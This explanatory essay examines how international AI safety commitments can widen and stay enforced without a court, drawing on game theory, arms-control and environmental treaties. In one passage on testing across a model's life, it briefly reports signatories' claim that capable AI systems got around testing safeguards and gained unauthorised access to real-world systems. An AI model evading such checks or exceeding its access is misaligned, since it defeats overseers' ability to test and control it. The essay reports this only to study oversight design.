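# Widening International AI Safety Commitments Without a Court

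## What AI safety commitments cover, and what stands in for a court

International AI safety commitments are promises by governments and AI developers to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Typical commitments cover testing models for dangerous abilities before release, reporting serious incidents, and keeping people in charge of military decisions. Most began narrow, and no international court can rule on whether the parties keep them.

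The current series of commitments began with the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. They warned that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could do serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and they singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They held the developers of these models especially responsible for safety and named testing as one way to meet that responsibility. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies in proportion to them, which could differ by country, and to meet again in 2024. The Declaration sets no deadline for testing, doesn't specify what tests must look for, and doesn't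 provide for an inspector.

### Legal force, monitoring and courts

Critics who call an AI safety commitment toothless may mean that it creates no legal duty, that nobody checks whether the parties keep it, or that no court can rule on a breach. These are separate issues, and older agreements combine them in ways that may surprise a newcomer.

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, was legally binding until it expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. It gave no court a role, and disagreements went to a commission of American and Russian officials. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States had no tribunal to turn to.

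The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, combines non-binding standards with detailed reviews. Its 40 Recommendations are a soft instrument, the usual term for a declaration, code, guideline or decision that creates expectations but no legal duty. Yet examiners from other countries visit each member, grade it on every Recommendation and publish a report, which a finance ministry may well fear more than it fears many treaties.

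Of the AI instruments, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI creates legal duties. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Few of the other instruments have anything like the Task Force's examiners. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, for instance, company boards oversee the audits and no public authority receives reports, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

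Some promises are too vague for an inspector to monitor or a judge to rule on. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. In the Chinese news agency's looser version, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

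### Four ways for a commitment to widen

A commitment's scope can grow in four ways: it can cover more risks and activities, impose stricter duties, include more parties, or apply to more stages of an AI system's life. Testing before release shows how these differ. In the simplest case, a company promises to check, before releasing a new model, whether it would help someone carry out a cyber attack.

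A commitment widens by risk when it requires the company to look for more kinds of danger. The backers of the Paris Call, a joint text of governments and companies from November 2026, wanted evaluations to include malicious use and loss of control, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. A civil-society coalition went further that year and demanded, among other things, that companies test for increased suicidal thoughts and mental health disorders among users, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Each added risk needs its own tests. A laboratory can measure a model's hacking skill by giving it hacking tasks, but it can detect effects on mental health only by studying users over time.

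A commitment is stricter when it requires a company to do more about the same risk. At Bletchley the governments only encouraged testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 and 22 political leaders signed, asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call is non-binding, so its signatories do not yet have the rule they want. A rule is stricter still if a bad test result stops the release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements since 2023 and found that in many of them the test result decides whether a company may continue developing or deploying its model. Miotti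 and Wasil, whose work it reviews, would also require the developer to show that the model is safe, instead of requiring the regulator to show that it is dangerous.

Commitments can widen by party, with more companies or countries taking on the same duty. Counting signatures can mislead, because for a duty to test frontier models, the signature of one country where companies build them matters more than a dozen from countries where nobody does. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reported that the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had 61 signatories, including China, but that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed. The list of endorsers of the September 2026 call does not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

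Finally, commitments can cover more of a system's life. A test before release leaves out the months in which a developer trains a model and uses it internally, and everything that happens after the public has it. Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty that requires oversight of development once training passes a set amount of computation. For the period after release, the developers in the Paris Call undertook to provide ways of interrupting a model. The signatories of the September call gave a reason to check earlier when they noted that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A check required only at release comes too late for a model that can break out of its own test.

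Progress in one respect can require concessions in another. Hoxtell found that European negotiators in the Council of Europe talks accepted a less prescriptive treaty so that more countries might join.

### The instruments from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The table lists the main instruments by date. Little public information is available on three of the latest entries. The White House announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents without specifying a starting date, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The list of signatories to the Paris Call comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). A Haber names ten participating companies,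 while Libnanews counts seven.

Accounts also differ on the declaration that the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) adopted at Shenzhen. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) presents it as a roadmap that includes AI governance. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the text only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion of the subject. The second account is safer to rely on because it describes the declaration's wording.

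| Date | Instrument | Form | Parties | Subject | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of frontier AI | Further summits |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Company pledges | 16 companies at first | Risk thresholds and testing | Companies to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature) | Treaty | States that ratify, in Europe or beyond | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Review mechanism |
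| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declaration | 61 signatories, without the US and UK | Open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI | Next summit in India |
| 21 Sept 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders' statement | 22 leaders | Testing, shared standards, incident reports | Open to more signatories; possible UN institution |
| Sept 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Summit outcome | US and China | Risks, benefits and incidents | Next exchange due by November 2026 |
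| 29 Sept 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary accord | President Trump and heads of large AI companies | Internal controls and audits | Company boards |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Joint call | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil-society groups (A Haber) | Evaluation, accountability, early warning | Open to more signatories; no timetable |
| Nov 2026 | APEC Shenzhen Outlook | Non-binding declaration | 21 economies | Trade and growth, with a brief passage on AI | Yearly summits |
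| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding, Shenzhen | Understanding that officials reported | US and China | Human involvement in military decisions | None explained |

### Why governments keep courts out

To rule on a dispute over a frontier model, a court would need to know how the developer trained it, what it can do and where its defences are weak. This is the information that governments and companies guard most closely. Even the public directory that the Paris Call foresees, to which participants would contribute voluntarily, would contain only non-sensitive results. A government that brought a case might also have to reveal how its intelligence service discovered the breach in order to prove it.

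Even if judges got the evidence, they would face technical questions on which specialists disagree. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard model evaluation as an immature science, that small changes to a prompt can shift the result considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. It is also not obvious what a result proves. Righetti, one of the researchers they discuss, argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it doesn't show the dangerous ability in a test, but may still be harmless if it does. For example, a model can answer questions about biology and still be no use to an amateur who wants to build a weapon.

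Anyone with the records can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which makes a rule based on computing power look easier to judge. But the proposals in the same review put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and specialists disagree on whether to include the computation developers use to improve a model after its main training run. States could settle such points in a treaty, but until they do, a court would have to make policy to decide a case.

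Courts are also slow. Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over pulp mills on a river the two countries share, and the International Court of Justice gave its judgment in 2010. That case concerned measurable pollution from fixed factories. Heim and Koessler, two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, want regulators to revise computing thresholds for AI as often as every couple of months. A judgment after four years would concern a model that its developer had long since replaced.

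The most important reason is probably security. Governments rarely let outsiders judge what they regard as a matter of defence, and the two leading AI powers are especially reluctant. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. China has no such acceptance in force. Even the Council of Europe's convention exempts national security uses of AI. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described Chinese models as a danger and an American lead as the best defence against them, which suggests that his government is not about to accept a common judge.

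### How common courts are in other treaties

AI is less exceptional in this respect than it may seem. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2007) examined a random sample of treaties and found that only about half had a provision for settling disputes. Her larger project, introduced in a working paper (Koremenos 2009), samples randomly from four fields: economics, the environment, human rights and security. The resulting book, *The Continent of International Law*, uses a sample of 234 agreements, about half of which have a dispute provision. The share is below a third among environmental agreements and about twice as high among human rights agreements.

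These figures overstate the role of courts. A "dispute provision" can be anything from encouragement to hold friendly talks to binding adjudication, in which a court or arbitral tribunal makes a ruling that the parties are legally required to obey. The share of treaties backed by a court is therefore well under half. The sample also covers only treaties, so it leaves out the kind of soft instruments that make up most of the table above.

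When an international agreement has no provision for settling disputes, the omission is seldom an oversight. *The design of dispute settlement procedures in international agreements* draws on the political scientists Abbott and Snidal for the point that states give up some sovereignty when they hand decisions to an outside body. According to Koremenos, governments accept this loss deliberately, when the problem they are trying to solve calls for it.

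Agreements without a court use substitutes. The parties may report on themselves, or submit to peer review, in which other parties or their experts examine a member's conduct and publish recommendations. They may also meet regularly to revise the terms. Some treaties have a compliance committee, a standing body that looks into possible breaches and recommends remedies without acting as a court. People who want much tougher AI rules also tend to propose such bodies. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the scientists and public figures who called in 2025 for international "red lines" on AI asked for a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent oversight body. Scholefield and her co-authors would give the authority to pause a model's development to a network of AI safety institutes, the government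 bodies that test advanced models, rather than to a court.

### The case against commitments without legal force

Many researchers think the existing instruments change little. Scholefield and colleagues report the complaint that AI faces less oversight than other high-risk industries and that many initiatives rest on voluntary promises or broad principles. During the Council of Europe negotiations, civil-society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch feared that even a treaty would be only a declaration of principles if it lacked enforceable rights. The reasoning is that a promise with no penalty for breaking it will attract parties that already meant to do what it requires, and that those parties will drop it when a competitor gains ground. On this view, a long list of signatories shows only that the text requires little.

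Koremenos (2014) concludes that an agreement can be meaningful without inducements to comply, and cites Beth Simmons's finding that human rights treaties without formal enforcement can still prompt enforcement elsewhere. Domestic courts and campaigners are the most obvious sources of that enforcement. It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI, because the public cannot tell when a laboratory has skipped a test, whereas a person beaten by the police knows it happened. The AI commitments are too new to show on their own whether such agreements work without a court. The better evidence is the record of arms-control, environmental, anti-corruption and financial agreements that have operated without one for decades.

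## When parties keep a commitment that no court enforces

Suppose two rival developers have each promised to test their models fully before release. Each would gain by skipping the tests while the other runs them, but both would rather that both test than that neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If the rivals face it only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But when they face it repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did last time. The promise may then become a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

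### How quickly the others must notice

In each period, a party earns R if everyone complies, T while it cheats undetected, and P once the others find out and stop cooperating for good, where T > R > P. The weight the party gives to the next period is d, so if d = 0.9 per quarter, a gain next quarter counts for 90 per cent of the same gain now. The detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, is k periods.

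A party that always complies earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A party that cheats from the start earns T for k periods and P ever after, which adds up to (T(1 − d^k) + d^k P)/(1 − d). Compliance pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9 per quarter, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh 0.48, the agreement can survive a lag of up to six quarters. If the reward for cheating rises to T = 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the longest tolerable lag falls to two quarters, even though the monitoring has not changed. So if a head start in AI becomes more valuable each year, inspections that were good enough when the parties signed may stop being good enough.

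The tolerable lags also depend on how patient a party is. For a company short of cash, or a government that expects to lose office, d might be 0.8, and the lags drop to three quarters and one.

Discovery is often a matter of luck, so a second version gives the others a chance p of catching the cheat in each period. Compliance then pays if:

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P))

With the first set of numbers, p must be at least 0.11, and with T = 9 it must be at least 0.33. A chance of 0.11 per quarter means an average wait of nine quarters, longer than the six-quarter maximum from the first formula. The average wait can be longer because a cheat who might be caught next quarter can't count on the full nine. Unpredictable inspections therefore deter cheating more than equally frequent scheduled ones.

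Both formulas show only that compliance can last once the parties expect it of each other. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is again the best reply. The formulas also leave out the harm an honest party suffers while the other cheats. That harm doesn't affect the honest party's own temptation to cheat, but it may well determine whether that party signs.

### A lead that ends the game

The threat of lost cooperation works only if the parties will keep dealing with each other. Suppose a party needs m quarters of secret work to gain an irreversible lead. If m is no longer than the detection lag, the others find out too late to do anything. If the lead is also worth more than R per quarter, cheating beats compliance however patient the party is.

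Even a small chance of such a lead can make cheating pay. With the first set of numbers and a lag of only two quarters, the commitment passes the basic test easily (0.81 against 0.5). But if the cheat might also secure a permanent lead worth 20 per quarter before the others notice, cheating pays when the chance of that exceeds about 8 per cent.

Whether AI offers a lead of this kind is unknown, but a government that believes it does will act on that belief. The gaps between competitors are short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would reach the frontier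 in perhaps a couple of years. A breach that stayed hidden for six months could thus be worth as much as the whole gap between the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties won't trust each other, and they make verification central to their proposal, which would keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

### Punishments that hurt the punisher

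When the others stop cooperating to punish a cheat, they too earn the lower payoff P instead of R. The cheat can therefore offer to drop the matter and resume cooperation, and the others would gain by accepting. If a party foresees this before it cheats, the threat of punishment will not deter it.

The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, holds that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett objects that the theorem assumes the parties can't renegotiate, even though governments renegotiate all the time. If renegotiation is possible, the result may not hold for three or more players. A large breach also calls for a harsh penalty, and harsher penalties tend to do more harm to the countries that impose them.

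A threat to suspend cooperation temporarily is easier to believe than a threat to end it permanently. How long the suspension must last depends heavily on how quickly the other parties discover the cheating. With T = 9 and discovery after one quarter, four quarters without cooperation are enough to wipe out the cheat's gain. If discovery takes two quarters, the suspension must last twelve quarters, and the other parties are much less likely to sustain a three-year penalty than a one-year one.

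Penalties are also more credible if the punishers have their own reasons to impose them. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whose members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. They feared that production would otherwise move to those countries, so the restrictions served their own interests. When Russia threatened not to comply, an implicit threat to its trade was enough. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

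The obvious penalty for breaking an AI commitment is to withhold advanced chips. This deters a country only if the supplier would otherwise sell it chips, so a government that already denies chips to a rival on security grounds cannot use the penalty against that rival.

### Why states break their promises

The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that breaches very often don't come from a calculation of advantage, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that parties break their word on purpose. They also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, judged by the concerns it exists to protect. They attribute breaches to unclear rules, to a lack of the staff, money or technology to carry the rules out, and to social and economic changes beyond a state's control. Their remedies are clearer rules, better ways of talking through disputes, technical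 and financial help, and openness about what each party does. Punishment seems not to address these causes, and it may provoke a chain of retaliation that does more harm than the breach.

Political scientists call this the managerial school. Its main support is that states mostly comply, although few treaties provide for penalties. Chayes and Chayes, however, hold that nobody can establish the general level of compliance by counting, and they treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption. They also cite the whaling convention, whose members fully respected their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

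Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenge the managerial school in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, arguing that a high rate of compliance may show only that treaties lack depth, meaning that they require little departure from what the parties would have done anyway. States choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

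In one model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains from a mutual reduction but gains more by cheating. To support a 5 per cent reduction, the injured side must be ready to retaliate for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation can't support a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs and on a discount factor of 0.95, but the same pattern follows whenever the temptation grows faster than the benefit.

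Downs and colleagues don't think enforcement requires a court. Like most of their opponents, they suspect that the best arrangements are decentralised, with the parties themselves imposing the costs. If they are right, an AI agreement without a court can still be deep, provided that its members can impose large enough costs on a cheat. They reject the hope that openness alone will be enough. The formula supports them on this, because if discovery changes nothing and the cheat still gets at least R, no detection lag of one period or more is short enough to make compliance more rewarding than cheating.

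### Evidence that would separate the two schools

Compliance rates can't settle the dispute between the enforcement and managerial schools, since both expect them to be high. Downs and colleagues propose looking at the depth of agreements instead, especially in fields where the rules have grown stricter. The enforcement school expects penalties to grow with the duties. Downs and colleagues find this pattern in world trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorised retaliation only once, while the World Trade Organization, which has more demanding rules, authorises it automatically unless the members unanimously object or the offender makes amends. The managerial school would gain support if a series of treaties became much stricter and their members still complied with only advice and assistance.

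Another test is who commits the breaches. If weak capacity is the cause, poor states should be the main offenders, and assistance should stop the breaches. In the trade cases that Downs and colleagues list, the offenders include the European Community, the United States, Japan and Canada, none of which lacked competent officials. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, which left little room for misunderstanding, yet the United States built two of nearly 36,000.

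Some cases fit either account. International rules once limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and crews ignored them. From 1978 a new convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the change to transparency, because an inspector can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Separating the two effects would require evidence from ports that inspected ships but had no power to detain them.

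The enforcement school also has difficulty explaining the treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces around the end of the Cold War, which were deep but had no provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built otherwise. That is reasonable, but it shows how much depends on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty. They admit that their cases are counterexamples rather than a typical sample, and that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

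An informative case for AI would be a wealthy developer that missed a clear duty with a set deadline, because neither lack of money nor confusion could explain the failure. But a government with no specialists in model testing might still need help more than threats.

### Why Barrett's coalitions stay small

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties have already joined. A government can also stay out, and Barrett's best-known result explains why many would. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), written for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example in which N identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country cuts its pollution by q and receives a net benefit of wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut by all countries, w is what each unit of that total is worth to each country, and c determines how fast the cost of cutting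 rises.

A country that acts alone considers only its own benefit and cuts w/c. Each member of an n-country agreement considers the benefit to all members and cuts nw/c. Outsiders benefit from the members' cuts but still cut only w/c. For ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25, the payoffs are as follows.

| Signatories | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
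| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries sign, each earns 20,000, but a country that leaves earns 32,600 as long as the other nine stay. In an agreement of four, a member earns 5,600 and would earn 6,200 outside. In an agreement of three, a member earns 4,600 and would earn the same outside, so it gains nothing by leaving. The agreement settles at three countries and captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

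The general rule behind the table is that a member of an agreement of n countries gains (w²/c)(n − 1)(3 − n)/2 by staying in. This is zero at n = 3 and negative for any larger n. Raising w, the value of solving the problem, doesn't bring in a fourth member. It only increases what the world loses by stopping at three, since the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation is w²N(N − 1)²/(2c).

Other cost and benefit curves produce agreements of other sizes, from no members to every country. But when many countries are involved, Barrett finds large agreements only where full cooperation would be barely better than no cooperation. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members cut their emissions by less, and one departure among many changes those cuts too little to hurt the country that left. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reaches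 the same conclusion with a repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the countries are identical, that members maximise their joint benefit, and that outsiders lose no trade, technology or reputation by staying out. Barrett's work on the Montreal Protocol shows what happens when outsiders do face such losses. The result also depends on the number of countries. If there are only two, both sign, which is encouraging as long as the United States and China continue to dominate the problem.

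AI safety also differs from pollution. In Barrett's example, a ton of pollution avoided is worth the same whoever avoids it. If the main danger in AI comes from the least careful developer, restraint by nine developers may achieve very little without the tenth. The tenth then has more reason to join, because its decision determines whether everyone is safe. If it refuses anyway, the other nine have less reason to continue their restraint.

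Barrett's theory implies a trade-off between adding parties to a commitment and making its duties stricter. He notes that countries may do better with a broad, shallow treaty than with a narrow, deep one, particularly if the total cost of acting falls as more of them take part. Under a broad, shallow treaty, every country can be a member and still free ride by promising too little.

### A model of voluntary commitments in an AI race

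*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. It extends the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster by a factor s. The first to finish wins the prize, and if they tie, they split it. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

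If both developers skip precautions, both finish s times faster but may lose the prize in a disaster. They are jointly better off being careful if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But a single developer is tempted to overtake a careful rival, so caution spreads unaided only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the probability is between them, both developers would gain from safety but neither chooses it.

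Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. A developer may refuse openly and take risks without penalty, or promise and cheat. It may also promise, keep its word as long as its partner has promised too, and punish a partner that cheats. Punishment slows the cheat and, to some extent, the punisher. In a simulated population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever does best, open refusers dominate at low risk. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who promise and punish take over. At higher risk, developers are careful without any promise. Punishing all risk-takers, whether or not they promised, also suppresses risk-taking at low risk, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. An outside institution that punishes only broken promises has much the same effect as punishment by the players. If punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some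 cheats survive.

Han and colleagues' model gives a good reason to let parties choose whether to join: the others then know to be wary of any party that openly refuses. It gives less reason to expect parties to keep their promises without a court. Players in the model learn of a breach in the next round, so there is hardly any detection lag. In the main example, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer, and few governments could slow a foreign laboratory that much. Han and colleagues also call the agreements binding and suggest securing them with legal contracts.

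The model's treatment of low risk needs particular caution. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the disaster also harmed the public, precautions would become worthwhile for society at a much lower level of risk.

### How an agreement to limit frontier AI might end

The repeated game has no last period, but treaties often do. If the parties know when an agreement will expire, nobody can punish a breach in the final period, so each expects the others to cheat then. Cheating in the period before would therefore lose them no future cooperation, so they expect cheating then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A detection lag makes the problem worse, because breaches near the end are discovered only after the agreement has expired.

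Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this problem for a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that no party can switch off another's data centres, and that reputation is the main reason to comply. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which it ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave.

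Finke compares several ways to decide when to raise the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and developers who expected the cap to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. An absence of AI incidents is weak evidence, because systems under the cap may be harmless when more powerful ones would not be, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope is the best criterion, but experts don't agree on what progress would be enough, and governments may not accept an expert council's verdict.

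He therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the cap. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The chance of renewal gives the parties something to lose in the fifth year, which a fixed expiry would not. But an extension also needs agreement, so a government that expects to win a race could refuse.

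Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. He includes this clause only because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up. Earlier clauses of this kind have caused trouble. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and many states still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party that can leave openly at least has an alternative to cheating in secret. But if one of the two leaders withdraws, the other parties get only four months' warning.

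## General treaties first, specific duties later

A framework convention sets general duties and a standing meeting, and leaves the specific duties to later agreements. It is meant to change, whereas Barrett's choice between a broad, shallow treaty and a narrow, deep one assumes that the terms stay as they were at signing. A government that would refuse a strict rule now may accept a vague one, and find a few years later that the strict rule is less burdensome than it feared. But there may still be no specific duties by then, because the governments that wanted a vague treaty still want one.

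### The tools for adding duties

The first treaty usually sets an aim, obliges members to take suitable measures towards it, and creates a Conference of the Parties, where members meet regularly to review the treaty and decide on changes. Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of whether AI needs such a treaty, that the general duties are binding even before anyone has spelled them out. Members then often set up scientific panels or a monitoring network so that they can negotiate limits using the same measurements.

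The strongest tool for adding duties is a protocol, a separate treaty under the convention. Negotiators agree on a text, which then binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament. An amendment, which changes the existing treaty, usually needs ratification too.

Many treaties put technical details, such as lists of substances, in annexes that members can change more easily than the treaty itself. Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, a two-thirds majority can add a species to the main lists. The change takes effect after 90 days for every member that hasn't entered a reservation. Unlike a new protocol, it therefore binds members that do nothing.

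A few treaties let a majority adopt changes that bind the minority, such as "adjustments" under the Montreal Protocol. The Conference can also decide how members should apply the treaty. These decisions take effect at once but seldom create legal duties.

| Tool | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Negotiators, then each state by ratifying | States that ratify | About 2 to 6 years (air pollution) |
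| Amendment | The Conference, then a set number of states by ratifying | Usually states that ratify | About 2 years (Montreal Protocol) |
| Annex change | Usually a large majority of the Conference | Members that don't opt out | 90 days (CITES) |
| Adjustment | Consensus or, failing that, a special majority | All members | 8 to 10 months (Montreal Protocol, 1990 and 1992) |
| Decision | Usually consensus | Seldom anyone in law | Immediate |

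### Eight protocols on air pollution

In the 1970s, acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and much of the sulphur that caused it came from power stations in other countries. Governments from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. They promised only to try to limit air pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible. But the convention built on a monitoring network, EMEP, which estimated how much of each country's pollution landed on its neighbours. The first protocol funded this network, and the later ones limited pollutants.

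| Adopted | Subject | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Monitoring | Share the cost of EMEP | 1988 |
| 1985 | Sulphur | Cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993 | 1987 |
| 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | Return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 | 1991 |
| 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | For most parties, cut emissions by 30 per cent by 1999 | 1997 |
| 1994 | Sulphur again | Meet a separate ceiling for each country | 1998 |
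| 1998 | Heavy metals | Reduce emissions of cadmium, lead and mercury | 2003 |
| 1998 | Persistent organic pollutants | Ban or restrict 16 substances | 2003 |
| 1999 | Acidification, excess nutrients and ozone | Meet national ceilings for four pollutants | 2005 |

The commitment expanded to cover more risks, from sulphur to mercury and pesticides, and also became stricter. The 1985 protocol required every country to cut emissions by the same percentage. By 1994, scientists could estimate how much acid the soils and lakes in each area could absorb, and negotiators used these estimates to set a different emissions ceiling for each country.

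Britain and the United States refused to join the 1985 sulphur protocol. Britain ratified its successor, but the United States joined neither, although it did join the protocols on nitrogen oxides and heavy metals. A government can therefore belong to the convention without accepting the duty that would cost it most.

Later protocols also took longer to enter into force. The first sulphur protocol took two years, while those adopted in the 1990s took four to six. The 2012 amendments to the 1999 protocol, which added limits on fine particles, entered into force in 2019. If governments adopted a protocol on testing AI models in 2027, it would enter into force between 2031 and 2033 at the pace of the 1990s protocols.

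European sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 70 per cent since 1990, but the protocols don't account for all of the decline. France replaced fossil-fuel power stations with nuclear ones, heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989, and Britain switched from coal to gas. Some governments probably signed up to targets they expected to meet anyway, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

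### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its rules

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, was even less specific and did not limit any chemicals. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

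An adjustment can tighten the limits on any chemical already on the list. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the members at least every four years. A member must propose a stricter limit at least six months before a meeting. The members first seek consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. A government that can't accept the limit has to leave the whole Protocol, with a year's notice.

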